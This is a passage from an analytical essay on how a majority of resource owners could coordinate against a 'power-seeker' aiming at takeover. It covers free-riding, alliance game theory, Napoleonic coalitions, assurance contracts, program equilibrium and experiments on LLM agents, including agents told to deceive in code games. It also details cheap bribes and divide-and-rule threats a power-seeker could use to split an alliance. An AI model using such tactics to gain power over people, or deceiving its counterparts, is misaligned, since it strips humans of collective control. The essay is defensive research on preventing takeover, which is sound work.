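Other choices are hard to divide. An alliance can have only one commander in a battle, for example. Christiano suggested lotteries for people who can't agree on how to use pooled resources, but someone who regards one of the possible outcomes as a moral disaster might refuse to take part. Choosing a joint goal would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, and the allies could start quarrelling over what to do after victory long before they win.

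### What a unified actor avoids

A power-seeker with no internal disagreements avoids most of these problems when it organises its own defence. Its parts have no reason to understate how much they need protection, and none of them gains by letting the others pay, so it can decide how much to spend without negotiating.

The power-seeker loses this advantage when it needs something from outsiders. If it has to buy chips from a company, neither side knows the other's lowest acceptable terms, so they may fail to trade even when both would gain. Outsiders may also suspect its intentions, so it has to offer better terms or show that it will keep its promises. An owner whose values rule out helping a power-seeker won't deal with it at any price.

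These problems are still easier than the majority's. The power-seeker can deal with one party at a time, and when the parties' possible values are equally likely, the best procedure for two parties loses only about 16% of the possible gains. It can also choose whom to deal with, as a buyer with several possible suppliers can, while a majority that needs all its members to agree can't replace one who holds out.

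### Making agreement easier

The majority could send a few representatives instead of negotiating as thousands of separate owners. Suppose the ten holders form two blocs of five. The defence costs 4.5 and is worth 5 to each bloc, so either bloc would build it alone if it had to. If both join, each pays 2.25 and has a net gain of 2.75. If only one joins, it has a net gain of 0.5 and the other gains 5. In the mixed equilibrium, each bloc joins with a probability of about 0.18, so the defence gets built about 33% of the time instead of 0.3%.

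If the defence cost 6 instead, neither bloc could justify building it alone. Each would know it was pivotal, so both would join. With fewer parties, a bloc also has less reason to understate its needs, because doing so is more likely to lose it the defence. But a representative has to find out how much the bloc's members value the defence and collect the money from them. If the members can refuse to pay, they will have the same dispute inside each bloc.

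A focal point is a solution that stands out, so people expect one another to choose it. The owners might all expect a rule such as "everyone pays 10% of their wealth", and spend less time arguing for other rules. A public list of five names could also solve the ten-holder problem without enforcement. If everyone expected the five to join, each of them would lose 0.1 by staying away. But the five would have good reason to dispute the list before accepting it, since being left off is worth 0.9 to each of them.

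A focal rule doesn't make anyone value the defence more. In the example with a thousand owners, those who value the defence at 1 would reject a flat charge of 2, however natural it seemed. They would accept a charge of 1, but that would raise only half as much money, which would help only if half a defence were useful.

Owners who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by refusing to help with the defence, because the others might not trade with them next year. This threat works best if the struggle is slow and people can see who has contributed. It is much less useful if the power-seeker could win in a single surprise attack, because nobody would be left to punish the free-riders.

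Overlapping values help most directly. If all the members want to stay alive, and everyone knows that the power-seeker might kill them, no member can plausibly claim that the defence is worth almost nothing to them. The group can then set a charge that even the member who values the defence least would rather pay than go undefended. It would still have to deal with members who admit that they need the defence but expect the others to build it whether or not they contribute.

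## Conflict inside the alliance and deals that split it

Allies who have agreed on what each will contribute to their defence may still expect to fight one another after they win. *Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2002) notes that the Soviet Union and the United States fought Nazi Germany together although both knew their interests conflicted, and that the winners of the French, Mexican and Russian revolutions soon turned on each other. An ally who foresees such a quarrel expects to gain less from victory, and so has less reason to contribute to it.

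### Three contestants and one prize

Suppose three equally strong contestants want a prize worth *V*. As in the earlier contest with linear costs, each one's chance of winning is their share of total spending. Two of them are considering an alliance against the third.

If all three fight separately and each spends *x*, one more unit from any contestant raises that contestant's chance of winning by 2*x*/(3*x*)². Each stops adding units when that increase, multiplied by *V*, equals the unit spent, which gives *x* = 2*V*/9. Each wins a third of the time, so each expects *V*/3 − 2*V*/9, or 0.111*V*. In general, *n* equal contestants each expect *V*/*n*² in this kind of contest, as Bloch (2010) explains in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*.

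Now suppose two of them form an alliance, but will have to fight each other for the prize if they win. Each would expect *V*/4 from that second fight, so winning the first is worth only *V*/4 to each ally, but *V* to the third contestant. By the formula for free-riding defenders, the allies win with probability (*V*/4)/(*V* + *V*/4), or 20%. The third contestant spends 0.16*V* and the allies spend 0.04*V* between them. Each ally expects 0.2 × 0.25*V* − 0.02*V* = 0.03*V*, about a quarter of what it would expect without an alliance.

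A binding promise to divide the prize equally removes the second fight. Victory is then worth *V*/2 to each ally. Each spends *V*/18, and together they win a third of the time, so each expects *V*/6 − *V*/18, or 0.111*V*. This is no more than they started with, because each still leaves some of the fighting to the other.

If the allies also choose their spending together, they act as a single contestant who values the prize at *V*. Each side spends *V*/4 and wins half the time. The alliance's expected payoff after spending is *V*/4, or 0.125*V* for each ally.

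| Arrangement | Chance that one of the two, or their alliance, wins | Each of the two expects | The third expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fight separately | 67% | 0.111*V* | 0.111*V* |
| Two ally, then fight each other | 20% | 0.030*V* | 0.640*V* |
| Two ally, with a binding equal split | 33% | 0.111*V* | 0.444*V* |
| Two ally, with a binding split and joint spending | 50% | 0.125*V* | 0.250*V* |

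Even the best alliance here makes its members only an eighth better off, while the third contestant's expected gain more than doubles. The two allies no longer compete with each other, so they spend less in total, which also benefits their opponent.

The first row assumes that the two would otherwise be fighting each other, which may not be true of people with good values. If they have to face the third contestant together, the important comparison is between the second row and the last. Their chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% when they expect to quarrel over the prize and each leaves the fighting to the other.

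All three would do even better if they divided the prize equally without fighting, because each would get *V*/3. Bloch notes that in many models the parties do agree to share peacefully, so economists have to explain why universal peace is not more common. But a power-seeker that wants the whole prize may not accept a third of it.

### How far the allies' values differ

Esteban and Sákovics studied a similar contest in which cost rises with the square of effort. Allies choose their own efforts and can't sign binding agreements. They found that, whatever the three contestants' relative strengths, no two would ever both want to form an alliance, and any alliance would benefit the contestant left out. They based these results partly on numerical calculations of many cases rather than a general proof.

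When three equally strong contestants fight separately for a prize worth 1, each expects 0.222. If two of them ally but will later fight each other, each ally expects 0.151 and their opponent expects 0.412.

These figures assume that an ally who loses the second fight gets nothing of value. Esteban and Sákovics also considered allies who each place some value on the other's victory, which is closer to the case of people with decent but differing aims. If each values the other's victory half as much as their own, the formulas give each ally 0.388 without an alliance and 0.328 with one. If each values it 90% as much, the figures are 0.500 and 0.485. The alliance still leaves both worse off, but the loss is only 3%, compared with about a third when the other's victory is worth nothing to them. The loss disappears only if the allies want exactly the same thing.

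If the members of a majority would be fairly content with each other's victories, they therefore have much less to fear from later quarrels. Members who regard each other's plans as worthless or harmful are in the same position as the three contestants in the table.

Earlier work by Esteban and Sákovics assumed that the members of an alliance share the prize efficiently instead of fighting over it. Alliances could then form, at least when the third party was much weaker than the other two combined. A power-seeker with 1% of the world's resources fits that condition fairly well, but the allies would need some way to keep their promises about sharing.

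### Why alliances form anyway

Since real alliances are common, the models must leave something out. Joining forces may make people more effective than the sum of their separate strengths. If strengths only add up, an alliance that will later break apart doesn't change its members' chances of winning. Two contestants with strengths of 5 and 2 might beat a third with strength 6 more often if they fight together, but each then has to beat the other, and the two effects cancel out.

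This changes if the chance of winning depends on the square of a group's strength. Bloch describes a case where effort is fixed and three contestants have strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. If all three fight separately, the strongest wins about 55% of the time. If the two weaker ones first fight together against the strongest, the strongest wins 42% of the time, the second 50% and the weakest 8%. Both allies gain, and the second-strongest becomes the most likely winner.

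With four contestants under the same kind of rule, the three weakest unite against the strongest if it is stronger than the two weakest combined. If they win, the two weakest then unite against the second strongest. An owner near the top of the majority might therefore hesitate to help defeat the power-seeker, for fear of being the next target.

Another explanation is that each side can spend only so much. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, found that alliances can benefit their members when the members' budgets are of intermediate size. In their contest, as Bloch describes it, whoever spends the most is certain to win. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a strong contestant can spend 0.4, and two weaker ones can spend 0.25 each in any fight. Without an alliance, each of the weaker two has an expected payoff of zero.

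Together they can outspend the strong contestant by putting in a total of 0.4. They then spend 0.25 each fighting each other, which leaves 0.1 of the prize, or 0.05 for each. They couldn't match their opponent if they could spend only 0.15 each, and if they could spend 0.35 each, they would waste so much fighting each other that beating the opponent wouldn't be worth it.

The allies in this contest choose their first effort together, so free-riding can't weaken them. The example also relies on the allies having too few resources for a quarrel that would use up a very large amount. A majority that owned nearly all the world's resources might not have that limit.

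Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* surveys other influences, including complementary efforts, information sharing between allies, and favouritism towards one's own side. Experiments suggest that favouritism matters. *Brothers in Arms*, an experiment published in 2010, found much less free-riding among allies than theory predicts, even though they had no contact with each other and didn't play repeatedly. It also found that this solidarity could fade quickly, or vanish, once the enemy was gone. The allies may have expected to fight each other later, but this did not discourage them from making an effort against the enemy.

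Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, found, however, that victorious allies were more likely to fight each other when a peaceful division would give one more than the other. Because they anticipated this, they did worse against the outside enemy. The two experiments suggest that allies can sometimes ignore an approaching quarrel, but not when one of them expects an unfair share. Conflict among its members would therefore be a greater concern for a very unequal majority than for one whose members expect to divide the future evenly.

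Refusing to join an alliance can also be a bluff. Konrad and Morath (2018) studied two players who decide whether to form an alliance without knowing each other's strength. Strong players have some reason to stand alone, so a weak player may also stand alone to look strong and deter attack. An owner who declines to join the common defence may therefore need it more than the owners who joined.

### A separate peace

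A power-seeker can split the majority instead of waiting for it to fall apart. The most obvious way is to offer one member a better deal than the others.

Suppose a power-seeker holds 40 units and three owners hold 20 each. A side's chance of winning is its share of the units involved, the losing side loses everything, and the owners only want to keep what they have. If all three resist together, they win 60% of the time, so each keeps 12 units on average. The power-seeker offers the first owner peace in return for 5 units. The owner accepts, because keeping 15 units for certain is better than keeping 12 on average.

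The power-seeker now has 45 units against the remaining two owners' 40. Each of them can expect to keep about 9.4 units, so the second owner will accept an offer to keep 10. The third owner then faces 55 units alone and expects to keep about 5.3. In total, the three owners end up with about 30 units on average, when they could have expected 36 by staying together. After each deal, the power-seeker can offer the next owner less, and an owner who suspects the others of negotiating has good reason to sign first.

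This assumes the power-seeker keeps its word. If it defeats the third owner, it will have 75 units to the other two's 25, and nothing in the example stops it from taking the rest. An owner who foresees this will value the offer at much less than 15.

*Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* models a conflict in which one party can offer the other a payment to avoid a fight. If offers are binding, theory predicts settlements that strongly favour the party making them. If they aren't, it predicts that nobody will offer anything and the parties will always fight. In laboratory experiments, binding offers reduced conflict, but they were more generous than predicted and people still turned down 30% of them. Some owners might similarly refuse a humiliating peace that was in their material interest. A power-seeker with a reputation for honouring its treaties could split a majority much more easily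 than one that had already betrayed a partner.

### Bribes that cost almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes get a committee to vote against its own interests at no cost, if the outsider can pay more for a vote that decides the outcome than for one that doesn't. Bribing a large alliance may therefore cost a power-seeker little, even when every member has a great deal to lose.

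His example has three neighbours who own a green area together and decide by majority vote whether to sell it to a developer on terrible terms. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus compensation for their whole loss from the sale if their vote is decisive. Each neighbour is therefore a penny better off voting yes, whether or not their vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies for the votes.

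The same trick works on a larger scale. Suppose 99 owners vote on whether to dissolve their alliance, 50 votes are enough, and each owner would lose a million dollars if the alliance ended. The power-seeker promises a dollar to everyone who votes to dissolve it, plus a million dollars to anyone whose vote is decisive. All 99 vote to dissolve it, so no single vote is decisive, and the power-seeker pays only 99 dollars while the owners lose 99 million dollars in total.

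The owners must believe that the power-seeker would pay if it had to. If exactly 50 voted yes, each of those votes would be decisive and the power-seeker would owe about 50 million dollars. A power-seeker without that much money, or without a reputation for paying its debts, couldn't make a convincing offer.

The owners can't protect themselves just by talking to each other, because voting yes is best for each of them whatever the others have promised. Dal Bó found that the outsider can't buy their votes cheaply if they can make binding agreements with one another, if the outsider can't tie its payments to such detailed information, or if voters suffer personally for casting the wrong vote, such as by losing their next election. Dal Bó concluded that votes should be secret when voters mainly care about the outcome. When representatives answer to other people, an open vote may be better because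 their constituents can punish them.

Requiring a unanimous vote to dissolve the alliance would also help. Every yes vote would then be decisive, so the power-seeker would owe all 99 owners a million dollars each. Vetoes, which make agreements hard to reach, can thus also protect an existing one. But if each new action also needed unanimous consent, the power-seeker could block one by paying a single owner.

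Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, looked for the cheapest way to guarantee that a committee passes a proposal. The buyer publicly offers small bribes to a large majority of the members, who accept because they expect the proposal to pass without their votes. They found that larger committees are cheaper to buy, but that committees are more expensive to buy when they have both a demanding majority requirement and diverse members. The alliance's internal differences could therefore give it some protection against being bought.

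Alliances whose members can leave without a vote may be even more exposed. When just five of the ten holders in the earlier example pay for the defence, each gains only 0.1 from staying in, so a bribe slightly above that is enough to make one leave, and the defence then fails. If the other five holders replace those who leave, the power-seeker has to bribe six of the ten, so that at most four remain. The six bribes cost a little over 0.6 in total, while the defence brings the group a net gain of 5.5.

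### Punishing whoever resists first

Bribes that depend on what other people do are one form of divide and rule. A power-seeker can also make threats that depend on what others do, and if the threats work, it never has to carry them out.

Suppose a power-seeker with 40 units faces two owners with 30 each, and the stronger side always wins. It demands a tribute of 10 units from each owner. Together they could defeat it, but it announces that it will attack whichever owner calls for resistance, and that the other will pay no tribute and receive half of whatever it takes. If the first owner calls for resistance, the second can help and keep 30 units, or stand aside and finish with 45. If the first expects the second to stand aside, it is better off paying the tribute and keeping 20 units. The same reasoning applies to the second owner, so both pay, and the power-seeker never has to attack or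 reward anyone.

The second owner may foresee that after the attack, the power-seeker would hold 55 units to the owner's 45 and could demand whatever it liked. Divide and rule works better on people who care mostly about the near future, or who trust the power-seeker to spare them.

Threats can also exploit differences in what people care about. Christiano listed "value-sensitive bargaining" as one way his argument could fail. In Dai's button game, the player with less to lose from a disaster wins without having to press the button. A power-seeker facing an alliance can direct this kind of threat at the member who is easiest to frighten.

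Suppose one member values an ancient forest at 10 units, and the power-seeker could burn it down at a loss of 1 unit to itself. The power-seeker threatens to do so unless that member leaves the alliance. If the power-seeker cares only about influence, it has nothing like the forest for the member to threaten in return, only resources. The other allies could retaliate, but those who don't care about forests may not want to risk much to protect one.

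Carrying out the threat would leave the power-seeker 1 unit poorer, so the member might not believe it. But with 98 other owners watching, the power-seeker might burn the forest to make its next threat more believable. The alliance could discourage such threats by never giving in to them. A reputation for refusing would protect every member, but only the one whose forest burned would bear the loss, so each member would rather someone else refuse. The allies could agree to compensate anyone who loses something by refusing, though money would not be enough for a person who thinks the forest irreplaceable.

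### Holding an alliance together over time

If the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, allies can punish a member who breaks their agreement. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies when such punishments can deter whole groups from breaking an arrangement together. An owner and a power-seeker who make a separate deal are such a group, since both have to agree to it.

Their first example involves three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, who decide each month which two of them will share a room. Ann and Bella share at the start. Bella gets 2 from sharing with Ann but would get 3 with Carol, and Carol would rather share with Bella than be left out, so Bella and Carol are tempted to move in together. Suppose everyone expects that, if they do, Carol will share with Ann from the next month onwards, leaving Bella on her own with 1. Bella would gain 1 for a month and lose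 1 in every later month. She will stay with Ann if she cares about all the later months combined at least as much as the present one.

Carol isn't punished in this scheme and even does well out of it. Deterring Bella is enough, because the move needs both of them. Ali and Liu call the person singled out for punishment a scapegoat. They proved that sufficiently patient players can use scapegoats to sustain any arrangement that gives each player more than a certain minimum. If no two players have exactly the same interests, that minimum is what a player could secure alone, so deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals.

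The exception is a group whose members' interests are perfectly aligned. Nobody can punish one of them without punishing them all, so they can act as one person and guarantee themselves a better outcome. If the players are patient, even a tiny difference in interests removes this protection. A power-seeker whose copies all want the same thing would have it, unlike a majority with differing values.

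Allies could use a scapegoat scheme to deter members from making a separate peace. But a similar scheme could keep the majority paying tribute to the power-seeker, by threatening to punish one member of any group that tried to stop. Ali and Liu's theorem describes which arrangements can last, but not which of them people will choose.

Two defectors could use money to share their gains so that both benefit. Ali and Liu found that whether this makes an arrangement easier to break depends on whether others can see the payments. In their example, a firm buys ten units, each worth 1 dollar to it, from two suppliers who can produce them at no cost. Without the threat of later punishment, the firm can play the suppliers off against each other and keep all 10 dollars. The suppliers would prefer an arrangement that gives them 3 dollars each and leaves the firm with 4.

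Suppose the players weigh the whole future twice as heavily as the present. If the firm makes a side deal with one supplier, everyone can see how the two divide the money, and any division gives one of them a reason to refuse. If the firm keeps at least 4 dollars, the arrangement ends and the suppliers get nothing in future. The supplier in the side deal then gets at most 6 dollars now, which is worth 2 dollars a round when averaged over time, less than the usual 3. If the firm keeps less than 4 dollars, the others ignore the side deal and the firm loses money.

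A secret payment defeats this scheme. The firm can give the supplier all 10 dollars now, which is worth 3.33 a round, and take everything in later rounds, which is worth 6.67. Both do better than before. The other supplier knows they made a deal but can't tell who profited from it, so it doesn't know which one to punish. Ali and Liu proved that groups able to make secret payments can act as a single party, and that in this example the firm again ends up with everything.

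If the firm stands for the power-seeker and the suppliers for two owners defending a common position, the majority has a strong interest in making its members' dealings public. Owners would also find it easier to stay together if they could pay one another secretly. But as with free-riders, threatening to punish members later doesn't help if the power-seeker can win before the punishment comes.

### The coalitions against France

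The wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France (1792–1815) show several of these problems. Austria and Prussia were at war with France in 1792, and Britain, Spain, the Dutch Republic and several smaller states joined them the next year. In some of their treaties, the allies promised not to make peace separately.

Prussia made peace anyway, at Basel in April 1795. It was short of money and more interested in Poland, which it was dividing up with Russia and Austria. In secret articles, France offered the prospect of land east of the Rhine in exchange for Prussian territory to the west. French armies had already overrun the Dutch Republic, which became a French ally in May. Spain made peace in July and joined the French side a year later. Austria kept fighting on the continent until 1797, when it gave up Belgium and received Venice.

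Later coalitions failed in similar ways. Russia quarrelled with Austria and left the second one. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. He then gave Prussia Hanover, which belonged to the British king, and this set Prussia and Britain against each other. Prussia finally fought Napoleon in 1806, but its eleven years of separate peace had left it facing a much stronger France. Austria stood aside, and Napoleon crushed the Prussian army before Russian help could arrive. The next year, Prussia lost about half its territory.

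In March 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field. Britain also promised the other three five million pounds for that year, divided equally, so they had less excuse to leave for lack of money. None of the four could negotiate separately with France, and the alliance was to last twenty years, well beyond the expected end of the war.

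Napoleon abdicated about a month later. The treaty contributed little to his defeat, since he had already lost most of his army in Russia in 1812 and a decisive battle at Leipzig in 1813. Earlier promises not to make a separate peace had failed when France was winning. By 1814 an ally who left would have been abandoning the likely winner, so the promise was much easier to keep.

The treaty also left the allies to argue over Poland and Saxony. In January 1815, less than a year after the four allies had defeated France, Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France against Russia and Prussia. The dispute brought the four close to war, but they settled it, and Napoleon's return from exile in March brought them back together.

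These allies may have been less reliable than usual. Bloch reports an early estimate that states honoured only 27% of their alliance commitments when war came. Later researchers looked at the conditions in each treaty, such as whether it required help in that kind of war, and put the figure at about 75%. Even at 75%, four allies deciding independently would all keep their promises only about a third of the time.

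### Does balancing usually work?

Some theories of international relations predict that states will unite against any state that threatens to dominate them. In one model that Bloch describes, a group of countries with more than half of all resources can conquer the rest. A country survives if at least one such group would lose its majority without it. Suppose four countries have 40, 30, 25 and 5 units. Any two of the largest three can form a majority, so each of those three survives. No majority needs the fourth, so the others may divide it among themselves. Keeping a power-seeker in check therefore doesn't guarantee that the majority's smallest members will be safe from the larger ones.

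Europe's states eventually stopped Napoleon, but other conquerors succeeded. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Some advisers had urged those states to unite against Qin, while others had recommended making terms with it. Qi stood aside while the other five fell, then surrendered almost without a fight. In the second century BC, Pergamon and Rhodes helped Rome fight Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, and later came under Roman domination themselves.

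A few famous cases can't show how often balancing fails. Conquests attract more attention than wars that a strong alliance prevented, and it isn't always clear which states were trying to dominate the rest. Distance, disease and the difficulty of governing new territory also stopped many conquerors, whatever their opponents did. Napoleon's worst defeat came after he marched into Russia, when most of the other continental powers were officially on his side. But Qin and Rome do show that states don't reliably unite in time, even when the danger is obvious.

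Rulers in 1795 wanted land, and a province that went to Prussia couldn't also go to Austria. Holders of good values may care about some of the same things, in which case they would lose less than those rulers did by letting an ally have its way. But the main coalitions against France had only four or five major members, and each could tax its own subjects. Thousands of independent owners would find it harder to agree on quotas like those of Chaumont, and harder still to collect them.

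France was also less united than the power-seeker in the question. Napoleon relied on allies who deserted him as soon as he began to lose, including Saxon troops who changed sides during the battle of Leipzig. His victories also rarely eliminated an opponent for good. Austria lost four wars to France and still joined the winning side in the fifth. The allies would have fewer chances to learn to cooperate against a power-seeker that destroyed or disarmed everyone it defeated.

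## Contracts made and enforced by AI systems

Thousands of owners would struggle to agree on quotas, but each may soon have an AI system that can negotiate continuously at almost no cost. In a paper for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) divides the cost of coordinating into finding the right people, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements, and claims that AI is drastically reducing all three. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to make it cheaper to find out what people want and to check whether they keep their promises. Arrangements that once worked only in theory might then become practical. Forethought has doubts about voluntary contracts and free-riding, but also thinks near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals and hold each other to account.

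Each saving would ease a different part of the majority's problem.

| What AI could make cheaper | Obstacle it would ease | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding partners | Thousands of owners can't all meet | Owners may prefer to stay out |
| Learning what people want | Nobody knows what a defence is worth to each owner | Owners gain by understating it |
| Drafting terms | Talks take years while the enemy grows | Owners disagree about what is fair |
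| Checking compliance | Owners can cheat in secret | Someone has to punish the cheats |
| Committing credibly | Allies expect one another to break promises | Threats become credible too |

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier gives the optimistic example of a factory that wants to increase its emissions. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. In his example, the AI agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a collective price for accepting the pollution. If the factory pays only members, every resident has a good reason to join. A defence against a power-seeker also protects people who stay out of the alliance, so they don't have the same reason to join, even if the alliance can form quickly.

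Easier bargaining does very little for the ten holders who can each gain 1 from a defence costing 4.5, because Dixit and Olson already assumed that everyone who attends bargains perfectly and without transaction costs. If the holders decide at random whether to attend, AI that removed the cost of attending would only raise their chance of building the defence back to about 0.3%.

### Contracts that need every signature

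An assurance contract would help the ten holders more, because it changes what happens when someone refuses to sign. Suppose the contract requires each holder to contribute 0.45, takes effect only if all ten sign, and stops them from building the defence in any other way. If the other nine sign, a holder gains 0.55 by signing and nothing by refusing. If anyone else refuses, nobody contributes or gains anything, whatever this holder does. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better.

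The ban matters because nine holders would otherwise be tempted to build without the tenth. The holders could give control of their money to a program that releases it only after all ten have signed, but they would also have to make sure that nobody could raise the money elsewhere.

The contract also gives every holder a veto. A power-seeker could block it by paying one holder slightly more than 0.55, even though the defence would bring the group a net gain of 5.5. A holder could also refuse out of spite or by mistake. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of refusing, all of them will sign about 82% of the time in a group of ten, about 13% in a group of a hundred, and almost never in a group of a thousand.

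The holders could require only eight signatures, so that the contract would survive two refusals. But if eight others were going to sign, a ninth who signed would give up 0.50 for a defence they would have had anyway. Signing would therefore no longer be weakly dominant, and the holders would again have to hope that others sign.

A variant called the dominant assurance contract, which the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed in 1998, pays signers if the contract fails. For example, an organiser could offer to build the defence for 0.50 from each of the ten holders, and promise to pay each signer 0.05 if anyone refuses. A signer gains 0.50 if the contract succeeds and 0.05 if another holder blocks it, while a holder who refuses gains nothing in either case, so even a holder who expects the contract to fail does better by signing. If all ten sign, the organiser collects 5, spends 4.5 and keeps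 the difference.

This works well when holders are pessimistic, but not when someone hostile wants the contract to fail. A power-seeker could pay one holder slightly more than 0.50 to refuse, and the organiser would then owe the other nine bonuses totalling 0.45. A holder who values the defence at only 0.30 would also refuse to pay 0.50 for it. Organisers who expected either problem would be reluctant to offer the bonus.

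### Holding the loser to the result

These contracts assume that signers will pay what they owe. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes two ways to get people to cooperate when they will meet only once. One is to change the payoffs from outside, and the other is to make conditional promises binding.

Wei Dai gives an example of what countries lose when they can't make binding promises. Countries A and B both know that A would have a 90% chance of conquering B in a war, and that the war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. With binding promises, they could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on nine of the ten faces. Each country would have the same chance of winning as in a war, and together they would save two trillion dollars.

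But if A loses the roll, it can still go to war. B would then lose its independence 90% of the time by the die and 9% of the time in the war that follows, or 99% in total. If B values its independence enough to fight for a 10% chance of keeping it, it will also prefer fighting to rolling the die. A could offer B compensation for surrendering, but A could take it back after taking over the country.

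Members of the majority also need binding promises for their deals with each other. In the earlier contest between three equals, an alliance whose members spent jointly and were bound to split the prize equally was worth about four times as much to each ally as one that would end in a fight over the prize.

Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the parties have met the conditions. This suits the ten holders, who each owe a fixed sum, much better than it suits A and B, because B can't hand over its whole country to a neutral program, and A would still have its army after losing the roll.

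Krier expects courts to enforce contracts and doesn't claim that AI agents can replace the state. He accepts that a ruler can break a promise when nobody is powerful enough to enforce it. He also says that someone who intends to release a pathogen isn't a party to bargain with. The same might be true of a power-seeker.

### Programs that read one another

AI systems might sometimes be able to trust each other without a court by inspecting how the other makes decisions. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this idea in 2004. In his setting, each person writes a program to play a game for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different one.

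The prisoner's dilemma shows how this helps. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single game, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each.

Suppose instead that both players submit a program with the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". The programs match, so they cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, even though they play only once and no court can punish them.

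Comparing the text is a fragile test, however, because an extra space is enough to make the programs defect. Two companies that independently wrote programs with the same behaviour would almost certainly fail to cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that instead try to prove how the other will behave.

A program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

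Two copies of DUPOC cooperate when they meet, as long as the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on forever. When Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% thought the search would reach its limit and the programs would defect.

The explanation comes from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a short proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs will cooperate". A short proof of it would cause both programs to cooperate, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

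The same reasoning makes an apparently friendlier program behave worse. When two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") meet and can search for long enough, each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could have a similar problem if they cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict betrayal. Greater openness could then end their cooperation. Critch and colleagues recommend that, before becoming more open, such institutions adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other side will.

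DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. It can prove this for many programs that aren't copies of it, which gives people a reason to write programs that are easy to check. But even simple pairings can be hard to predict. Critch and colleagues couldn't prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, though they suspect that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

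If the method works for larger groups, the ten holders could each submit a program that pays 0.45 after proving that the other nine will pay. This would serve the same purpose as the assurance contract without a court. Any holder could still block the arrangement by submitting a program that refuses or is too complicated to check.

Most current AI systems are also much harder to analyse than these programs, because their behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned weights. An owner could let a short, readable program make the decision instead. The others would then have to verify that this program controlled the owner's money and that the owner couldn't replace it after they had paid.

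### What AI agents do in experiments

Language models can already read and write programs of this kind fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code for 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with nearly all the names in the code scrambled.

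That accuracy might be good enough for two players but is less impressive for ten. If a holder's AI had an independent 88% chance of judging each of the other nine programs correctly, it would judge all nine correctly only about a third of the time. Newer models may well do better, although an opponent could also write code meant to fool them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent revised its program after seeing its opponent's previous code. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of the honest ones.

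In a simulation where successful types of player became more common, pure payoff maximisers took over in a coin-collecting game, while both honest and deceptive populations were stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All of these games had only two players, who could see each other's code perfectly.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary contracts. Six models played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off, including a three-player public goods game, and each model was told to maximise its own points. In the contract version, every player proposed a set of payments that would depend on what the players did. The players voted on the proposals and then played under the winning one.

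CoopEval also tested mediators, which act for the players who delegate to them and can cooperate only if enough players delegate. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues for including mediation in the design of AI agents to promote fairness, efficiency and other social goals. The next table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved in CoopEval.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
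|---|---|
| No help with cooperation | 7% |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-performing models became more common, the figure with contracts rose to almost 100%, while the figure without any help fell to 2%. This is the most encouraging evidence for a majority that relies on AI contracts, since it suggests that selfish agents can learn to use them well. But the experiment enforced every contract perfectly, had at most three players in each game, let nobody opt out, and included no outsider offering bribes.

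The models' results are much less encouraging without contracts. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members. Before each round, agents could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

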